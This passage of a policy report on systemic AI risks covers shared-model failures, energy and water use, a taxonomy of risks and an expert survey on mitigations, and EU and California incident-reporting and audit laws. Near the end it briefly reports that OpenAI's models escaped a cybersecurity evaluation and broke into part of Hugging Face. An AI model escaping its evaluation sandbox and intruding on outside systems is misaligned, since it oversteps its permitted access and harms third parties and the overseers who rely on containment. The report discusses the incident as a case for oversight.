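The shared model causes no more failures on average than independent models, and it makes a day without any failure more likely. But each of its failures hits all ten firms. Whether this matters depends on how damage grows with the number of firms affected. Ambulances can go elsewhere if one of ten hospitals' systems goes down, but not if all ten do. If damage rises with the square of the number of failures, the average damage is 1 with the shared model (a 1% chance of 100) and about 0.11 with independent models. The shared model would have to be about nine times as reliable to do equally well, which is conceivable because a large vendor can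 spend more on reliability than ten small ones.

Buying from different vendors does not guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a plausible wrong option will attract any model. The finding is still worrying for uses such as screening job applications, where a candidate whom one employer's model wrongly rejects may be rejected elsewhere too.

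Shared judgements can cause trouble even when nobody has made an error. Bengio gives the example of banks that make similar decisions because they rely on the same model. If they all sell the same asset on the same day, they can cause the price fall each was trying to avoid. This is also a systemic risk in the sense used in finance.

Outages spread through shared infrastructure. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large part of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. According to Cloudflare, a database change doubled the size of a file that its bot-detection software reads. The file exceeded the software's limit, which crashed the software across the network. The worst disruption lasted about three hours. Nothing was wrong with either AI model, but a business that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both.

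TSMC is a different kind of single point of failure. If its factories stopped, existing chips would keep working, so AI services would continue, but the supply of new capacity would run out. Customers would have time to react but could not replace the factories quickly.

The 2025 report found no established method for predicting how an AI failure would spread from one sector to another. The remedies it mentions, technical standards and audits, mainly make each model less likely to fail. In the example above, halving the shared model's failure rate would halve the chance of losing all ten firms, but any failure would still hit all ten unless some had a fallback that worked without the model.

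### Energy for training and for use

Bengio's interim report projects the electricity needed for training. The largest training runs of 2023 took about 5 × 10^25 operations. Bengio estimates that such a run would use about 40 gigawatt-hours (GWh) on H100s drawing 1,400 watts each, including cooling. This reasonably assumes that the chips run at about half their peak speed. If the energy used triples every year, a single training run in 2030 would use 40 × 3^7 = 87,480 GWh, or roughly 90 terawatt-hours (TWh). That is over half as much electricity as all US data centres used in 2022.

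Energy use for training roughly triples each year because compute grows about fourfold while the energy needed per calculation falls by about 26% (4 × 0.74 ≈ 3). Small changes in this rate make a large difference over seven years. If energy use only doubled each year, the result would be about 5 TWh.

The projection, which implies 360 GWh for the largest run of 2025, held up fairly well for the first two years. Stanford HAI estimates that the most compute-intensive models in its data drew more than 100 megawatts in training, which would come to at least 240 GWh over 100 days. Five more years of tripling are much harder to believe. To use 90 TWh in 100 days, a training run would need about 37 gigawatts, more than the 29.6 gigawatts Stanford HAI gives for the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. The interim report also warns that power grids may be unable to keep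 up. Its 90 TWh figure is best read as a demonstration that the trend has to slow.

Everyday use also takes more energy than training. Google and Meta reported in 2022 that it accounted for 60–70% of the energy for their AI work. Stanford HAI gives about 0.42 watt-hours for a short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the 40 GWh in Bengio's example would power some 95 billion queries. A service with a billion queries a day would use that much energy in about three months. Long reasoning tasks use far more energy per query, so everyday use probably now takes an even larger share.

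### How much of the total is AI

The 2025 report put AI's share of data centre energy use at 10–28%. A later estimate that Stanford HAI cites is near the middle of that range. It has AI systems drawing about 9.4 of the 47 gigawatts that data centres used in 2024, or 20%. The 29.6 gigawatts of AI capacity should not be compared with the same 47, because capacity is calculated as if every chip sold ran at full power.

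The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projects about 945 TWh for 2030. The 2025 International AI Safety Report had quoted a forecast of more than 1,000 TWh by 2026, which was higher partly because it included cryptocurrency mining.

Forecasters have overestimated this kind of growth before. Internet traffic rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2020, while data centres' electricity use rose only 6%, because the equipment became more efficient. Efficiency gains have not kept pace with AI's growth so far, and they may be partly offset by the rebound effect, in which cheaper use leads to more use. If the energy per query halves and people send three times as many queries, total consumption rises by half. But some of those extra queries would have come without the efficiency gain.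 The 2025 report's evidence for the rebound effect comes from earlier technologies, and the report gives no measurement of the effect for AI.

### Emissions, water and local strain

Emissions depend on the amount of energy used and its carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas released per unit of energy. Electricity for US data centres averages 548 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, almost 50% above the national average. At that intensity, a 40 GWh training run would emit about 22,000 tonnes, compared with 15,000 on average US electricity. Differences between models can be far greater. Stanford HAI estimates that training emitted about 73,000 tonnes for xAI's Grok 4 and about 600 for DeepSeek V3. Companies often subtract such emissions from their reported totals by paying for renewable energy or carbon offsets, but this helps the climate only if the projects they fund would not have happened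 otherwise.

AI's water use is easy to misjudge. According to Stanford HAI, a year of GPT-4o queries may consume up to 1.6 billion litres, more than the drinking water of 12 million people. But people drink only a small part of the water they use. At the 144 litres a day that the 2025 report assumes for a household, the same quantity would supply about 30,000 households for a year. Figures also vary with whether they count all the water withdrawn or only the water consumed, which is mainly lost to evaporation. An Intel chip plant in Arizona withdrew 10.6 billion litres in 2023 and consumed 1.9 billion. Saving energy can also increase water use, because the most effective common method of cooling data centres works by evaporating water.

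AI's climate harm is still small on a global scale. The 2025 report's figures imply that AI causes 0.06–0.17% of all greenhouse gas emissions. The International Energy Agency expects all data centres together to stay below 1.5% of energy-sector emissions through 2035. It also estimates that wide adoption of existing AI applications, for instance to run factories and power grids more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5%, which would more than offset AI's own emissions. However, the agency sees no momentum that would ensure such adoption, and data centres will produce emissions whether or not it happens. Oil and gas companies also use AI to find and extract more fuel.

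The environmental burden also varies by place. Data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity demand to 2030, but in Ireland they already used over 20% of all electricity in 2023. A more efficient factory on another continent does not relieve a town's strained grid or shrinking aquifer. At present, the environmental case for concern is stronger locally than globally, and assessing it requires figures on each site's power and water use. Developers publish few of these figures, and the EU AI Act's reporting rules focus on the energy used in training, although everyday use probably takes more.

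## The Uuk taxonomy and the expert survey on mitigations

Risto Uuk led two papers from November 2024. The first collects the systemic risks from AI that academics write about, and the second reports which measures experts think would reduce some of them. Uuk is head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. According to a Nexa Center talk notice, *Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, he contributed to the process that brought systemic risk into the EU AI Act.

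Both papers take the term "systemic risk" from the Act, so they mostly cover risks outside the 2025 report's systemic group. They share authors with the International AI Safety Report. Lucia Velasco, who worked on the taxonomy, and Rishi Bommasani, who worked on the survey, also wrote for the 2025 report. Carina Prunkl, who also worked on the taxonomy, co-led the writing of the 2026 report. Because of this overlap, agreement between the papers and the reports is not fully independent evidence.

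### How the taxonomy came about

For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues searched the databases Web of Science, Scopus and MyHein for documents that paired a term such as "artificial intelligence" with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "existential risk" or "societal impact". In a trial, about 25% of the results from this search were relevant, compared with 13% from a looser search that did not require exact phrases.

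The full search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract and settled disagreements by discussion. They then checked 112 documents in full and kept 86. Most of the 26 they rejected did not discuss risks.

The Uuk taxonomy has 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. "Control" means AI acting against human interests. "Harms to non-humans" covers animals and any future AI that can suffer, and "irreversible change" covers lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships.

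Uuk and colleagues separately list 50 sources of risk, which are factors that cause or contribute to a harm. Pollution is a risk, for example, and energy-intensive computing is one of its sources. Distinguishing the two is useful because one source can lead to several harms. If many hospitals depend on a single AI provider, a fault could interrupt treatment, and the provider could also raise its prices. Reducing the dependence would help with both problems, while a more reliable model would help only with the first.

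### How it compares with the 2025 report

The 2025 report came out two months after the taxonomy, so Uuk and colleagues could not compare the two lists. The matches below are interpretations of the lists' descriptions.

| Category in the 2025 report | Closest risk in the taxonomy | Related sources in the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Economy | Ability to automate jobs |
| AI research divide | Power, in part | Winner-take-all dynamics; exploitation of data workers in poorer countries |
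| Market concentration | Power | Dependency on providers |
| Single points of failure | None | Centralised platforms; many users relying on the same models |
| Environment | Environment | Energy-intensive processes |
| Privacy | Fundamental rights, loosely | Surveillance capabilities |
| Copyright | None | None |

The report classifies a single point of failure as a risk, while the taxonomy classifies it as a source of risk. The taxonomy's classification is better because a shared supplier harms nobody until it fails.

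Copyright is probably absent because of the search terms. A lawyer writing about training data has little reason to use a phrase like "catastrophic harm" or "societal risk", so the search would have missed many papers on copyright. The absence is not evidence that academics consider copyright unimportant.

Much of the taxonomy belongs to the report's other two risk groups. Control and discrimination fall under malfunctions, and much of warfare, security, information and democracy falls under malicious use. The 13 categories are therefore not an expanded version of the report's six systemic risks.

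### What the taxonomy can support

Uuk and colleagues describe their work as purely descriptive: they record the risks academics discuss, without judging whether they are plausible, and list them alphabetically. They also suggest that policymakers could use the taxonomy to prioritise risks, and that AI providers should bear responsibility for wider harms to society. These may be good ideas, but the taxonomy doesn't rank the risks, so it doesn't show which ones policymakers should put first.

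The literature that Uuk and colleagues reviewed also fits the EU definition of systemic risk poorly. They quote the definition in full, including the condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, but they looked for any large-scale threat to society. Their search terms included "existential risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact", none of which is specific to frontier models. The paper's list dates 52 of the 86 documents to 2022 or earlier, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year. One document concerns the danger of finding alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Old papers can describe risks that newer models make real, but most of this literature is about AI in general, not the general-purpose AI named in the taxonomy's title.

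The distinction between risks and sources is sometimes unclear. The taxonomy lists "governance", meaning failures of regulation and oversight, as a risk. Such failures do harm mainly by allowing other harms, so they look more like a source, and the list of sources includes the similar "rapid development outpacing regulation". "Irreversible change" is also listed as a risk, but irreversibility is a feature that many harms could have.

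Other entries show signs of haste. One source is called "limitations in model generative accuracy", but its description is about convincingly realistic deepfakes, which is nearly the opposite problem. Two separate entries cover the use of AI for persuasion. The figure of 50 therefore depends heavily on how the team divided its material, and another team could easily have arrived at 35 or 70.

The authors acknowledge most of these limitations. They call the paper a first version based on a rapid review, and promise a more thorough one. They also say that they used few databases, chose keywords after a brief and unstructured look at the literature, made subjective screening decisions, and included many documents without peer review.

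No fuller version seems to have appeared by December 2026. The undated talk notice still refers to "early findings" and gives the same 13 categories and 50 sources. Uuk also contributed to a related project, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), which gathers 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. It covers AI risks of every kind, so it doesn't replace the promised review of systemic ones.

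### What the experts preferred

For the second paper, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk and a partly different team drew 27 measures from the literature, including technical safeguards and rules for developers. They invited 303 experts to rate the measures, and 76 responded. The experts' fields were AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons and bias.

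The respondents considered four risks: disruption of critical sectors; harm to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and other serious health risks; and harmful bias. Four measures illustrate the results. Each range runs from the risk where the fewest experts agreed the measure would be effective to the risk where the most did.

| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
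|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before deployment | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% |

The survey team also asked the experts to choose a top ten from the 27 measures. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits, and eight measures each appeared in more than 40% of the lists.

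The 40% figure is only slightly above what random choices would produce. If all 76 respondents had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the lists, and chance could easily have moved that share by several points. Support for audits is far above this level, so it shows a real preference. A measure that only just passed 40% might have no special support.

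The agreement figures are also unreliable for ranking the leading measures. If all 76 experts answered a question and 70% agreed, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points in each direction, even if they were a random sample of all experts. They were not a random sample, and three-quarters of those invited did not take part. People who already favoured regulation may have been more willing to answer a survey about it.

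Agreement also measures how many experts think a mitigation would work, not how well. A mitigation that every expert expects to reduce a risk by 2% would score 100%, while one that only half of them expect to eliminate the risk would score 50%.

### The assumptions behind the ratings

The survey team told respondents to assume that each measure had legal force, that developers carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This is a reasonable way to compare measures, because otherwise one expert might mark down an audit for being weak in principle and another for being hard to enforce. But these assumptions also exclude much of what goes wrong in practice.

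This problem affects audits and incident reports most, because they produce information that someone still has to act on. If auditors find 80% of the dangerous flaws in a model and the regulator makes the developer fix all the flaws they found before release, the danger falls by 80%. If the regulator gets only a quarter of those flaws fixed, it falls by 20%. Respondents were in effect judging something close to the case where every flaw found is fixed.

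The survey tested feasibility even more weakly. Respondents could tick "not feasible" for a measure, and the survey team counted anyone who left the box blank as accepting that the measure was technically feasible, though some of them may not have known. Respondents also didn't have to weigh the measures' drawbacks, so a measure could count as feasible even if it would delay every release by a year.

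Only six respondents (7.9%) came from industry. This is a serious gap, because developers know most about what these measures would cost and how they might fail. But developers also have an interest in saying that regulation will not work, so including more of them would not necessarily have made the results more reliable.

For the 2025 report's systemic risks, the survey's choice of harms is a bigger limitation. None of the report's six categories was itself among the survey's four risks, and the survey team did not recruit experts on labour markets. Disruption of critical sectors overlaps with single points of failure, but even there, auditing one model reveals little about how many hospitals rely on it.

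The favoured measures also suit risks traceable to a particular model. A developer can report an incident when its agent breaks into a computer system, but if thousands of firms each hire one fewer graduate, there is no incident to report, and no pre-release test would have detected the problem. The survey is decent evidence of what experts want done about dangerous models, but it does not show how to prevent job losses or cut emissions.

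### Which measures became law in the EU

The AI Act's incident-reporting requirement was already law when the survey came out, so it did not result from the experts' support. According to the law firm BCLP, providers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Under the Code of Practice, providers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on systemic risks and safeguards before they put a model on the market. Providers that do not sign the code must find another way to meet the Act's requirements.

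The code goes some way towards mandatory audits. According to the Krisyotam wiki's article on the code, signatories must have independent outside experts evaluate their models, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is worrying because it weakens the safeguard most in areas where few people have the expertise to evaluate models. The code also requires protections for whistleblowers, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

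These rules cover a different mix of harms from the one the experts considered. Harmful bias was one of the survey's four risks, but it is not on the code's compulsory list. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that this list barely mentions fundamental rights.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the powers took effect.

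It is too early to say whether this regulator is as competent as the survey assumed. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That might be enough to oversee the 5 to 15 providers that the safety chapter's drafters had in mind, but not to scrutinize hundreds of models closely. The code's meaning is also still being worked out. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) set out how to interpret the code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

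The EU AI Act requires incident reporting, the measure the experts favoured, and the requirement has already had one real test. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Act covered this incident but may not cover future ones.

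### Which measures became law in California

California's main law on the subject is Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before a release, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025).

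*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Developers know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives the state ways to check their claims. The developer therefore decides much of what a risk assessment under this law involves, so the assessment only partly matches what the experts were asked to imagine.

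Third-party audits have made less progress. Earlier proposals in California would have required them, but the final version of Senate Bill 53 did not, according to the law firm Steptoe. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws. One sets criteria for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors cannot carry out the audits the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because separate Californian rules could fragment the standards companies must follow. The survey did not cover this kind of cost.

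Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Annual audits are still not quite what the experts rated, because a developer could release several models between audits.

In November 2026 California's government recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, along with wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These proposals are not yet law. Large developers in California must currently describe any outside evaluation of their models, but Senate Bill 53 does not require them to commission one.
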